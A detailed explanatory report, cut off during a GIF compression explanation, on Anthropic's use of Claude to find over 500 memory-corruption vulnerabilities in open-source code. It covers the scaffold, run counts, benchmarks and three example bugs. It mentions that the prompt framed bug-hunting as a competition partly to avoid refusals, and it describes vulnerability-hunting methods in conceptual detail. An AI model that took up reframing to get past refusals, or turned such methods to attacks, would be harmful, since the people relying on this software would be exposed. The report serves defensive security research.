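# Anthropic's use of Claude to find bugs in open-source software, autumn 2025 to February 2026

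## What did Anthropic set out to do, and when?

On 5 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude, its family of AI models, to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. These were zero-days, meaning the software's maintainers did not yet know about them. The researchers put Claude inside a simulated computer with the source code and some ordinary tools, and left it to work out how to search. They checked its findings and began reporting the bugs to the projects. Anthropic made the announcement on the day it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

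Nicholas Carlini, Keane Lucas and Evyatar Ben Asher, who contributed equally, wrote the announcement with Newton Cheng, Hasnain Lakhani, David Forsythe and Kyla Guru. The work came from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which Logan Graham leads. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs*, describes the team as an internal group of about 15 researchers who stress-test the company's models and look for ways people might misuse them. Carlini is the most useful source because he has since talked about the project at length in public. Much of his earlier research was on how to attack AI models, and as late as March 2025 the Future of Life Institute, in *Defeating AI Defenses* (2025), introduced him as a security researcher at Google DeepMind.

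Carlini and colleagues wanted to find bugs in widely used code and help fix them before attackers found them. They also wanted to measure what Claude could do. In the podcast episode *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), from Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini said that he hunts for bugs because he likes it, and that Anthropic pays him to do so partly because it wants to know what its models can do. The team gave Claude general-purpose tools and no special instructions, because it wanted to see how far the model would get by itself. If the team had cared only about the number of bugs fixed, it would have built Claude the best tools it could.

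Because measurement was a goal, Carlini wanted a target that had already been through years of automated testing, so that nobody could dismiss the results as bugs in "random code that was untested".

### Open-source code and memory corruption

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and build into their own products. Few programmers write their own code to open a PDF or decompress an image. Most use a free library that thousands of others also use. A flaw in the library then ends up in every product that uses it, which is why Carlini and colleagues started with open-source software. They also pointed to the maintainers, who look after each project's code and decide what goes into it. For many projects, the maintainers are a small team or a few volunteers, with nobody assigned to security.

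The team looked mainly for memory corruption, bugs in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. These bugs occur mostly in programs written in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. Suppose a program sets aside 32 bytes for a setting, then copies the value in from a file without checking its length. A 40-byte value fills the space and overwrites the next eight bytes, which might hold another variable or the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who writes the file chooses what goes there. Often the program just crashes, but in a bad case the attacker takes control of it.

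That is a buffer overflow. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of the vulnerabilities it has disclosed lists a similar one in OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, which copied data into a 32-byte buffer without checking the data's length. Another common form is the use-after-free, where a program gives back a piece of memory and then keeps using it, although that memory may now hold something else.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *CyberGym* that memory bugs account for over 70% of the serious software flaws in figures published by Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. So the team's restriction to memory corruption still included a large share of dangerous bugs. It excluded many others, such as logic errors that let the wrong person log in while the program runs normally.

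### Fuzzers, sanitizers, severity and CVEs

Fuzzing has for years been the standard automated way to find memory bugs. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Google runs fuzzers on important open-source projects for free through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Wang and colleagues report that the service has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects since it started in 2016. When OSS-Fuzz finds a vulnerability, it saves the input that triggers it, alerts the developers and keeps testing until the fix works.

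A fuzzer usually runs small test programs, or entry points, rather than a whole application. Developers write each one to pass input to one part of the project, such as the routine that reads a file header. Large projects have many entry points. Wang and colleagues counted 1,748 across 431 of the projects in OSS-Fuzz.

Corrupted memory does not always cause a visible failure. The program in the example above might write its eight stray bytes and keep running normally. Testers therefore compile a special copy of the program with AddressSanitizer (ASan), which adds a check at each risky memory operation. When an input from the fuzzer causes a check to fail, ASan stops the program and prints a report of what went wrong.

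ASan checks for memory errors in the same way wherever the input came from, so Claude can read the code, work out a file that ought to break it and have that file tested exactly as a fuzzer's would be. This is much of the reason the team began with memory corruption.

Code that has been fuzzed for years still contains bugs. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects. This median excludes bugs that fuzzers haven't found.

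A crash is also weak evidence of how dangerous a bug is. Security professionals rate vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, often using a score out of ten called CVSS, by considering what an attacker would gain and how hard the attack would be. Two bugs of the same kind can get very different ratings. Anthropic lists the OpenSC overflow as low severity but an overflow in the operating system FreeBSD as high, because a stranger could use the FreeBSD bug to run code on the machine over a network without logging in. These ratings are judgements, and Anthropic warns on the dashboard that one maintainer may call a bug critical where another would call it low.

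A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its number, such as CVE-2026-40528 for the OpenSC bug, gives everyone a common name for the flaw. Counting CVEs is a poor way to count vulnerabilities, because maintainers can fix a bug without requesting an entry, and entries tend to lag behind discovery. When Wang and colleagues reported 34 zero-days they had found, ten had patches and only four had CVEs.

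### From benchmark to real software

Others had tried this before Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, searched millions of lines of code with systems they had built around language models, including Claude. They found real, previously unknown bugs as well as the ones the organisers had planted. Carlini acknowledged in the podcast that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had their own projects.

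The closest precedent came from Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They gave two OpenAI models the current code of those 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, with no hint about where to look, and asked for inputs that would trigger a crash. The stronger model, GPT-5, produced 56 crashes, which the researchers narrowed by hand to 22 distinct zero-days. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and seven zero-days, four of which GPT-5 had also found. Carlini later described his team using a strikingly similar method to find most of the 500, with Claude in place of the OpenAI models.

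Most of Wang and colleagues' paper is about a benchmark, also called CyberGym, which Anthropic used to track Claude's progress. It contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 projects, all taken from OSS-Fuzz. In the main task, a model receives a short description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It must write an input that crashes the old version under ASan but not the fixed version, so a crash from an unrelated bug does not count. This is easier than finding a bug from scratch, because the description often gives the rough location and cause, but it is still hard. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, solved 17.9% of the tasks, the best result of the eleven models in the paper's main comparison.

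Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, according to TakeoverBench's list. On 3 October it published *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), which said that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity and urged defenders to start using it. With a limit of $2 per vulnerability, Sonnet 4.5 solved 28.9% of the CyberGym tasks. With no such limit and 30 attempts at each task, which cost about $45 per task, it reproduced the bug in 66.7% of programs.

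Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 4.5 found previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in 5% of targets on a single attempt, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4. Over 30 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found them in more than 33% of projects.

Repeated attempts clearly help, but less than one might expect. If each attempt had had an independent 5% chance of finding something new in any given project, thirty attempts would have done so in about 79% of projects. The actual share was lower, which suggests that Claude could find something new fairly easily in some projects but not in others, however often it tried.

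While building Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had a small research team working on making Claude better at finding and patching vulnerabilities, according to its October post. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in February of "out-of-the-box" ability, they meant that they had put no special tools or instructions around the model, not that the company had never trained its models for security work.

Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November, according to the date on its *System Card* (2025), the report on abilities and risks that Anthropic publishes with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives scores for three models on all 1,507 tasks, with one attempt at each task. These scores appear below with the earlier result for Sonnet 4, which is only roughly comparable because the testers used a different set-up.

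| Model | Released | CyberGym tasks solved in one attempt | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 29.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 51.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 66.6% | Anthropic |

So a single attempt by Opus 4.6 succeeded about as often as thirty by Sonnet 4.5 had done four months earlier.

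Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that in late 2025 Opus 4.5 was "close to solving all tasks in CyberGym", but in the table it solved about half on one attempt. They were probably counting many attempts per task, which had more than doubled Sonnet 4.5's score, but they gave no figure. Anthropic similarly claimed that Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations", in a passage quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *Special edition*. Its CyberGym score of two-thirds is far from saturation, so that claim must rest on other tests or on repeated attempts.

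Still, the benchmark was clearly close to saturation, and a model may also have seen old bugs in its training data. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing bugs disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no significant difference. Ben Asher and colleagues still worried about it when Opus 4.6 reproduced a high share of old Firefox bugs, so they asked it to find new bugs in the current version, which nobody can have reported before. In two weeks, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities there.

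Hunting for unknown bugs in real software thus serves both of the team's aims, and Anthropic has kept it as part of its model testing. SecurityWeek reported that by July 2026 the company was scoring new releases on its own evaluation based on OSS-Fuzz. Academics have meanwhile made the CyberGym benchmark harder. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find a bug, trigger it and write the patch, across 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects.

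### The start date and the models

Anthropic has never said when the hunt that produced the 500 began. Autumn 2025 is a reasonable estimate, pieced together from indirect evidence.

The hunt seems to have begun at least weeks before the announcement, and more likely months. By 5 February, maintainers had already patched the three bugs that Carlini and colleagues chose as examples. The team's own researchers had validated the first findings and written patches by hand, and the team had brought in outside researchers as the volume grew. The October post shows that Claude was already finding new vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects by the start of that month, but it is unclear whether the team counted any of those towards the 500.

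Anthropic's dashboard is only weak evidence that the work began on 1 November 2025. Its figures cover findings "discovered between November 1, 2025 and November 2, 2026", but the company generated the page on 2 November 2026, so the range is a year and a day long and may just be a default filter. It is also unclear how much of the early work the page includes. Two of the three projects that supplied the February examples, GhostScript and CGIF, do not appear among its published CVE records, and the findings it does name have identifiers that begin with 2026.

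It is harder to establish which model did the work, because the people involved have described it differently. On launch day Axios, in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, credited Opus 4.6 with all of the more than 500 findings and reported that the team had tested it before its debut. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, did the same a day later. The announcement is less definite. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found high-severity bugs in heavily tested code, some of them decades old, but when they gave the total of more than 500, they wrote "we've found and validated" without naming a model.

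Anthropic then made the same claim as the journalists, which suggests that they had not simply run two statements together. In *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), which introduced a security product on 20 February, the company wrote that its team had found over 500 vulnerabilities "using Claude Opus 4.6". This is the most direct statement on record. Two weeks later, Ben Asher and colleagues returned to the looser wording, crediting "Claude" with the 500 and Opus 4.6 with the bugs in Firefox.

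In March, Carlini called the 500 "the result of a somewhat old project", mostly on OSS-Fuzz code, and said that the models had "gotten a lot better since then". That would be an odd description of work done entirely with Opus 4.6, which was then six weeks old and was the model he named when describing his newer results. He also said that the big step for him had been Opus 4.5, and that 4.6 improved on it further. However, one of the hosts spoke of the 500 as work done with 4.6, and Carlini did not correct this.

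The system card does not settle when Anthropic's team began using Opus 4.6. On launch day, a reader in the Hacker News thread *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026) complained that the card only referred back to the announcement for the 500 flaws. According to the card, Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training. The team could therefore have been using early versions of Opus 4.6 well before February, and Carlini confirmed that the team gets models a little before everyone else.

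That leaves two plausible explanations. The team may have run early snapshots of Opus 4.6 over the winter, in which case what Carlini remembered as old was mainly the method. This fits Anthropic's account better. The other explanation, which is closer to what Carlini said, is that Opus 4.5 or an earlier model found a good part of the 500, Opus 4.6 found more, and Anthropic credited the total to the model it was launching. A breakdown of the findings by model and date would show which is right, but Anthropic has not published one.

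Carlini said that the team used the same production models that customers can use, and that the model behind this work has since gone on general release. If the team did part of this work with Opus 4.5, then anyone with a subscription had much of the same ability from November 2025, more than two months before the announcement. The 500 bugs would also be weaker evidence of a leap from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which is how the launch-day coverage presented them.

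## How much guidance and tooling did Claude have?

In February, Carlini and colleagues described the set-up only briefly. They gave Claude a virtual machine (a simulated computer) containing the latest version of an open-source project, standard utilities such as Python and basic file-handling commands, and tools that security researchers use, including fuzzers and debuggers. A debugger pauses a running program to let someone inspect its memory. The team did not tell Claude how to use any of these tools.

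The team did not build what it called a custom harness. A harness, or scaffold, is the code and instructions that people put around an AI model to direct its work. One for bug-hunting might pick out risky functions, ask the model about one type of bug at a time and use a second prompt to test each suspected bug. Without such a harness, Claude had to plan its own search.

Axios shortened this to "little to no prompting". But Carlini and colleagues had not explained what the prompt asked for, where in the code Claude began, or how many times they ran it. Carlini explained all three in March on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

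### Claude in the fuzzer's place

To find the 500 bugs, most of them in OSS-Fuzz projects, Carlini's team ran Claude in place of a fuzzer at the entry points Google fuzzes. Claude had to produce an input that would make ASan report a memory error. The prompt presented the task as a security competition, partly so that Claude would not refuse it.

An entry point gives whoever uses it a lot of help. According to Google's *Setting up a new project*, someone must write at least one before a project can join OSS-Fuzz. In Google's example, a script compiles Expat, a library that reads XML data files, and a short test file called parse_fuzzer.cc, then links the two with a fuzzing engine, which generates inputs. The resulting small program takes any sequence of bytes and passes it to Expat's parser. The fuzzing engine normally supplies those bytes, but in Anthropic's bug hunt Claude supplied them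 instead.

Carlini acknowledged on the podcast that starting there had drawbacks. An entry point can call a function with data that the real application would never pass to it, so some of Claude's crashes could not happen in practice. Some entry points also had bugs themselves, and Claude would report the same one repeatedly. This was a particular problem with JavaScript engines, the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages. Some test programs placed the input inside quoted text, and Claude worked out how to end the quotation early and crash the test program without affecting the engine itself.

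Carlini still thought it was about the simplest place to begin. Someone had already built each project, and ASan would give a clear answer.

### One run, from container to candidate crash

The fullest description of a single run came in April, from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They were writing about a later model, but said they had used the same simple scaffold in their earlier bug hunts. Combined with what Carlini said in March, their description gives these steps for a run on an OSS-Fuzz project:

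1. A script starts a container, a closed-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer. It holds the project's source code and a copy of the program compiled with ASan. It has no internet connection.
2. The script starts Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude work on a computer, in a mode that never stops to ask a person for permission. It passes Claude the prompt.
3. Claude reads the code and forms a guess about what might break.
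4. Claude makes an input to test the guess, often by writing a short Python program that generates it, and runs the ASan copy on that input.
5. If nothing breaks, Claude revises the guess or looks for another. It may add lines to the code that print out what is happening, or use a debugger.
6. Claude stops when it has either a crash to report or nothing to report.
7. A second script runs the input on a clean copy of the program in a separate virtual machine. If ASan reports an error there too, the team has a candidate crash.

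In the previous section's example, a program copies a setting into 32 bytes of memory without checking its length. Claude might notice the missing check in step 3, write a file with a 40-byte setting in step 4, and see ASan's report a moment later. Real cases usually take longer, because other code has to accept the file before the faulty line runs.

In steps 4 and 5, Claude uses ASan to check whether a guess was right while it can still try another. In step 7, ASan filters out bugs that Claude has imagined. Anthropic wrote in its March post about Firefox that Claude works best when it can check its own work with another tool, which the company calls a task verifier, because it can use the feedback to keep trying until it succeeds. Such feedback is a substantial help, though it doesn't show Claude where to look.

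Carlini described his setup as roughly a ten-line script plus a container. He said that for some programs, Claude found an input that triggered ASan more often than not. Many of those crashes were uninteresting. The most common kind is a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use memory address zero and stops. He found that telling Claude to ignore these made it more likely to return something important, which probably also saved a lot of sorting.

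### Twenty runs at each entry point

Claude does not always reach the same result from the same prompt and code. Carlini recalled on Security Cryptography Whatever that the team had run Claude about 20 times on every entry point, and that at some of them only two runs found a bug.

If a single bug accounts for both successes, the best estimate of its chance of appearing in any one run is 2/20, or 10%. At that rate, the chance that 20 independent runs all miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so it has about an 88% chance of appearing at least once. In general, a bug with probability *p* of appearing in one run has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of appearing at least once in *n* independent runs.

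| Chance in one run | After 5 runs | After 10 runs | After 20 runs | After 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | over 99% |

A team that had run Claude once and moved on would have missed the 10% bug nine times out of ten.

The 10% estimate is uncertain. With two successes in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance is about 1% to 32%. Carlini was also counting successful runs at an entry point, and two successful runs may have found two different bugs. In that case, each bug had a chance closer to 5% per run, and 20 runs would find a given bug only 64% of the time. There must also be bugs that all 20 runs missed, so Claude could have found more than the 500 in this code.

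Later figures give some idea of how much the repetition mattered. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that they regularly test models on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects with roughly 7,000 entry points. With one run at each entry point, Opus 4.6 produced between 150 and 175 crashes of the mildest grade, about 100 of the next grade, and one that was more serious, which is a crash at under 4% of entry points. If the winter search went similarly, a single pass would have produced fewer than 300 crashes, including duplicates and minor ones. Much of the 500 must then have come from repeated runs or from code outside OSS-Fuzz, since Carlini said the code was "mostly" from OSS-Fuzz.

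Anthropic has not published the cost of the hunt. Twenty runs at each of 7,000 entry points would be 140,000 runs. Sonnet 4.5's thirty-attempt CyberGym test cost about $1.50 an attempt, which would put the hunt at around $210,000. The April post gives a much higher price for a newer model on harder code. A thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, or nearly $20 a run, and at that price 140,000 runs would cost up to $2.8 million. Both estimates are crude, and the team may have covered fewer entry points. Still, the hunt probably cost more than most volunteer maintainers could afford, even if each run was cheap.

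Carlini said he does not pay for his own tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. When a host asked why he ever stops running the model on a project, he said there is always more software to look at. He had no measurements showing where the discoveries would level off.

### From entry points to files

Entry points exist only where someone has written them, and they cover only the code they reach. For later work, the team stopped using them and varied the starting point another way.

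On the podcast, Carlini explained the method using the example of content management systems, the programs that people use to run websites. He used one general prompt for all of them. In it, he told Claude what sort of program it was looking at and that it had full use of a running copy, and asked it to find a security bug. He mentioned no particular kinds of bug. Only a line suggesting a file to look at changed from run to run.

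That line varies the runs. Without it, Claude tends to do roughly the same thing each time, so a hundred runs on one project would waste most of the effort. Starting each run at a different file spreads them out over the code. Michael Lynch (2026), in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, described the same loop from a conference talk that Carlini gave on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The script goes through the source files one by one, each time suggesting to Claude that the bug is probably in that file.

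The suggestion is usually false, since most files have no serious bug. Carlini's prompt for the content management systems therefore told Claude that there might be nothing there, and to report no findings if so. Claude also does not have to open the suggested file, and it sometimes finds a bug elsewhere.

To save effort, the team first has a model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or interprets raw data from the internet gets a 5. Carlini said he throws away the 1s and 2s and runs Claude on the rest. In April, Carlini and colleagues instead described starting with the highest-rated files and working down. Either way, Claude is likely to miss a bug in a low-rated file unless it reaches that file from a neighbouring one.

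The ratings do not need to be very good. Carlini still thought he could choose files a little better than the model by studying them one at a time, but he could never do that for the whole Linux kernel. He ran Claude perhaps five or ten times on each interesting-looking kernel file that ordinary programs could reach, and accepted that he might waste half the work on drivers that most computers never load. For Firefox, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports.

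Carlini told Claude what he wanted and had it write the bug-finding agent, including the longer prompt, which he guessed was about 30 lines long. So by this stage Claude was supplying some of its own guidance.

It is unclear whether any of the 500 came from the file-by-file method. Carlini said that the OSS-Fuzz hunt went through entry points, and that he used the file-by-file method on Linux and the content management systems. The April post includes this method in the scaffold from "prior" exercises but does not say which ones.

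### What Claude did with its tools

Claude had a debugger and a fuzzer available, but Carlini said on Security Cryptography Whatever that it usually just read the code, "to an annoying degree". He suspected that a better prompt would get it to use the tools more.

Claude was especially clumsy with GDB, a widely used debugger. A person using GDB stops the program at some line, looks at a variable, moves forward a few lines and looks again. Claude Code is not good at interacting with a running program this way, so Claude would instead run GDB from the beginning with a fixed list of commands, read the output, add one command to the list and start over. A session of ten steps takes 55 commands instead of ten, because each run repeats all the earlier commands. One of the hosts called this "quadratic", since doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the work.

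Claude sometimes used fuzzers. In two of the three examples that Carlini and colleagues published in February, it tried fuzzing first, found nothing, and moved on to other methods. Some of the 500 bugs might still have come from Claude just running a fuzzer. Carlini doubted this because OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing the same code for years and would already have found such bugs. He also said that the team had read many of the bugs and the logs of how Claude found them, and that they did not look like a fuzzer's work.

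The second reason is stronger. One of the podcast's hosts pointed out that people still find new bugs in heavily fuzzed software by setting up a fuzzer slightly differently, so years of fuzzing do not rule out a lucky new attempt. The full logs would settle the question, but Anthropic has published only a few short extracts.

Python seems to have been the most useful tool. Claude wrote Python programs to build the files and network messages that triggered the bugs, including parts that had to be calculated exactly. The reports to Firefox's developers included these programs, which, according to Carlini, the developers found somewhat easier to work from than the raw crashing file a fuzzer produces.

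### What "autonomous" means here

Anthropic has described Claude's independence in this work in several ways. In February it wrote of "out-of-the-box" ability, in March of models that "independently identify" flaws, and in April of bugs that a model "autonomously identified". Nolan reported a more exact account from Logan Graham, who said that the researchers chose the software and set the goal of finding security flaws, while the model chose its own methods.

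The extract from Nolan's article in Briefly's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* says that nobody had explicitly told the model to search for flaws, and that it flagged them on its own. The extract probably uses an earlier wording, because the article now says the opposite. By Carlini's account, the extract is wrong because every run began with a request to find a bug.

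Responsibility was divided roughly as follows in the OSS-Fuzz hunt and in the later file-by-file work.

| Decision | OSS-Fuzz hunt | Later file-by-file hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Which software to search | The team | The team |
| What kind of bug to look for | The team chose memory corruption | Claude, in the content management systems |
| Where to start | An entry point that developers had written | A file that a script suggested, after a model had rated it |
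| What counts as success | An ASan error | An ASan error, or a second copy of Claude where ASan cannot help |
| How many runs, and how much to spend | The team, about 20 runs per entry point | The team, five to ten runs per file for Linux |
| What code to read and what to suspect | Claude | Claude |
| Which tools to use, and what input to try | Claude | Claude |
| When to give up on an idea | Claude | Claude |

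Claude worked alone within each run. This is believable even without the logs, because nobody could have advised it through tens of thousands of sessions. People and their scripts controlled what happened between runs, including whether Claude examined a particular image library or went back for a twentieth try.

Anthropic has since adopted a definition along these lines. Its July 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, describes its OSS-Fuzz test as measuring "unguided" discovery "after initial prompting". The model is given an entry point and asked to find a vulnerability in fully patched software, but it gets no clues about that particular target. Unlike in the original hunt, the testers knew there was something to find, because Anthropic built this version of the test from about 830 entry points for which it already had crashing inputs. The model did not have this information.

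An ordinary fuzzer is also autonomous by this definition. It starts from an entry point that someone else wrote, uses ASan to detect success, and runs for months unattended. But a fuzzer's designers fix its method in advance, whereas Claude can abandon fuzzing, read the project's commit history, and try something nobody had planned. Graham's phrase about choosing its own methods fairly describes this difference, which the word "autonomous" alone leaves out.

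Of the things people supplied, the success test and the repetition probably mattered most, and each depended on the other. People would soon lose patience with a researcher who was right in only two reports out of 20, but with ASan to reject the other 18, the failures used only computing time. The method therefore works poorly for bugs that have no such test. When Carlini moved on to website software, where ASan does not detect a stolen login, he had a second copy of Claude assess each report and then checked the serious ones himself.

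### Was there really no custom harness?

The claim is confusing partly because "harness" has two meanings. To people who work on fuzzing, a harness is the entry point. The security firm Trail of Bits uses the word this way in its instructions for OSS-Fuzz, where one command builds a project's entry points with ASan and another runs a named "harness". Carlini also used it this way when he complained that some OSS-Fuzz harnesses have bugs. In that sense, Claude had thousands of harnesses. In February, Carlini and colleagues meant the AI sense, specifically a harness that would have given Claude specialised knowledge of how to find vulnerabilities.

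Even so, a critic could fairly object that OSS-Fuzz had done a large part of the job. Getting an unfamiliar C project to compile can take a person hours, and OSS-Fuzz already had the setup the team needed to compile perhaps a thousand of them with ASan enabled. *OSS-Fuzz integration*, by the developers of the Python code checker Pylint, explains that each project must supply files that download the code, install its dependencies, and compile the entry points. Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* says that when maintainers are not interested, outsiders can write the entry points and Google will host them.

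Writing a good entry point also takes judgement, because somebody has to decide which part of a large program handles untrusted data and work out how to call it correctly. Google (2024) reported on a year and a half of work on getting language models to write entry points and then to imitate more of a developer's workflow, which suggests that the job is not trivial. An entry point is therefore valuable to Claude because it identifies a place where hostile input gets in.

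Google and the maintainers did all of this preparation years earlier, for fuzzers, and anyone can download the results. It doesn't show where the remaining bugs are. Fuzzers had started from the same entry points, with the same ASan checks and far more attempts, and had missed these bugs. Giving Claude the same starting point as a fuzzer is the fairest available way to measure what Claude adds to existing methods.

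Other researchers treat this starting point as normal. Wang and colleagues used it in their search for zero-days. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, uses it in its CyberBench test, which gives models a project's source code and compiled entry point but no crash or description of the bug.

The later hunts also support Anthropic's case. Claude found serious bugs in the Linux kernel and in website software by starting from ordinary source files, so it can find bugs without an OSS-Fuzz entry point. This is weaker evidence about the 500 bugs because, according to Carlini, the models had improved a lot in between.

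"No custom harness" accurately describes how Claude searched, but it understates the preparation. According to Carlini, one of his colleagues spent probably a couple of weeks, and not more than a month, setting up the system that let Claude work on Firefox. Some of that time went into connecting the system properly to Anthropic's computers, and most of the result was reusable. Carlini himself usually starts a batch of containers on a single 100-core machine and leaves them running over a weekend.

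## How did Claude find bugs that years of fuzzing had missed?

Claude and the fuzzers started from the same entry points and had the same ASan checks, but they chose their inputs differently. A typical modern fuzzer takes a few sample inputs, changes some bytes at random and records each new input's coverage, meaning the parts of the program it reaches. If an input reaches code that no earlier one did, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Otherwise, the fuzzer usually discards it. Over billions of attempts, this can get a fuzzer deep into a program without anyone having to describe what the program does.

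Claude could run a fuzzer, but it could also read the code. In February, Carlini and colleagues described three bugs it found this way, in GhostScript, OpenSC and CGIF. They picked these from more than 500 because they thought the three showed what language models can do that other tools can't, so they are examples of the method at its best.

### GhostScript: a fix that missed a caller

GhostScript is a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude first tried fuzzing it and then reading the code, but found nothing significant. It then read the project's commit history, where developers record each change with a short message explaining it.

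One of the old commits was a security fix, which showed where the developers had made a mistake and what it was. Claude read the change, then searched for other code that called the same function, in case any of it lacked the same protection.

For example, a function might copy a list of numbers into a space with room for 16 and rely on its callers to check the list's length. The developers learn that one caller sometimes passes it 20 numbers, so they add a check to that caller. The bug remains if another part of the program calls the function without a check.

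Claude found such a place in GhostScript and quickly confirmed the guess by making a file that crashed the program. SC Media described the flaw as a stack buffer underflow, in which a program accesses memory just before the start of a buffer.

Human researchers have long searched this way and call it variant analysis. It suits a language model because the commit messages, the changes and the calling code are all text. None of that text affects which inputs a fuzzer tries.

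Carlini's team did not explain why fuzzers had missed this bug, so the case is weak evidence about the limits of fuzzing, though it is good evidence of how Claude searches. Perhaps no entry point led to the unprotected call, or inputs rarely reached it.

In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a message to the public open-source security mailing list oss-security, Malcolm (2026) identified what appeared to be the fixes for all three bugs. The GhostScript commit refers to a bug report that the developers have kept private, so the public can see the change but not the discussion behind it.

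Malcolm also found that only CGIF had put its fix into a release. GhostScript's latest release was from September 2025. Carlini and colleagues had described all three bugs as patched, but on 20 February anyone who relied on official releases of GhostScript or OpenSC still had the unpatched code.

### OpenSC: a risky function in rarely tested code

Claude also began its search of OpenSC, the smart-card tool, by fuzzing and then reading the code generally. When both failed, it searched the project for functions that programmers often misuse, and found several calls in a row to one of them, strcat.

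In C, strcat adds one piece of text to the end of another. It doesn't check whether the result fits in the buffer, so the programmer has to. Programmers can easily get this wrong when they make several calls in a row, because each piece may fit by itself even though the total doesn't. Suppose a program joins three pieces of 15 characters each in a 32-byte buffer. The first two take up 31 bytes, including the zero byte that C puts at the end of a text. The third brings the total to 46, so the last 14 bytes land outside the buffer.

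Calls to strcat are an obvious place to look for bugs. A text search can list every use of it in a project within seconds, and automated code checkers have warned about it for years. OpenSC's developers replaced it with strlcat, which takes the size of the buffer and cuts the text short if it won't fit. In *Re*, a reply to Malcolm on the mailing list, Schwartz (2026) quoted their explanation: "The strcat is a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs". Schwartz thought they saw the change as pointless and made it only to stop the reports, which is one reason to doubt how serious the bug was.

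Claude's contribution was to judge which function calls mattered. It picked out one where, in its reading, the combined text could be too long for the buffer. Carlini and colleagues then found that existing fuzzers had rarely run that line, because the program reaches it only when many conditions hold.

To expose this bug, an input must satisfy all the conditions and also supply text that is too long. A fuzzer that rarely reaches the line of code has few chances to supply overlong text there, which helps explain why fuzzing missed the bug. Claude could start at that line and consider what would make it fail.

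The team described crashing inputs for GhostScript and CGIF but mentioned none for OpenSC, although it wrote that it had validated every bug before reporting it.

### CGIF: how LZW compression works

CGIF is a small C library for making GIF images. Its bug is the most interesting of the three because finding it requires understanding how GIF compression works.

A GIF file has a palette of up to 256 colours and describes the picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, that refer to colours in the palette. It compresses this list with a method called LZW (Lempel-Ziv-Welch). The program that writes the file, called the encoder, builds a dictionary of sequences it has already processed. When a sequence comes up again, the encoder writes the number of its dictionary entry instead of the pixels.

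The description of *flexiGIF*, a program that makes GIF files smaller, sets out the method in a few steps, which amount to this:

1. Start with a dictionary that has one entry for each colour.
2. Find the longest sequence in the dictionary that matches the next pixels.
3. Write the number of that entry. This number is a code.
4. Add a new entry to the dictionary, made of the sequence just matched plus the pixel that follows it.
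5. Go on from the first pixel not yet written, and repeat from step 2.

With 256 colours, numbers 0 to 255 stand for single colours. GIF reserves two more codes, usually 256 for "clear" and 257 for "end", so the first new entry gets number 258. Here is what happens to a row of eight pixels that alternate between red (R) and blue (B):

| Pixels matched | Code written | New dictionary entry |
|---|---|---|
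| R | R | 258 = RB |
| B | B | 259 = BR |
| RB | 258 | 260 = RBR |
| RBR | 260 | 261 = RBRB |
| B | B | none, as the row has ended |

Eight pixels have become five codes. The saving grows as the row gets longer, because the dictionary gains longer sequences. The program that opens the file can rebuild the same dictionary from the codes as it reads them, so the file doesn't need to include it.

GIF limits the dictionary to 4,096 entries. When it is full, an encoder commonly writes the clear code, an instruction to discard the dictionary and start a new one. The clear code doesn't stand for any pixels, so each use makes the output longer.

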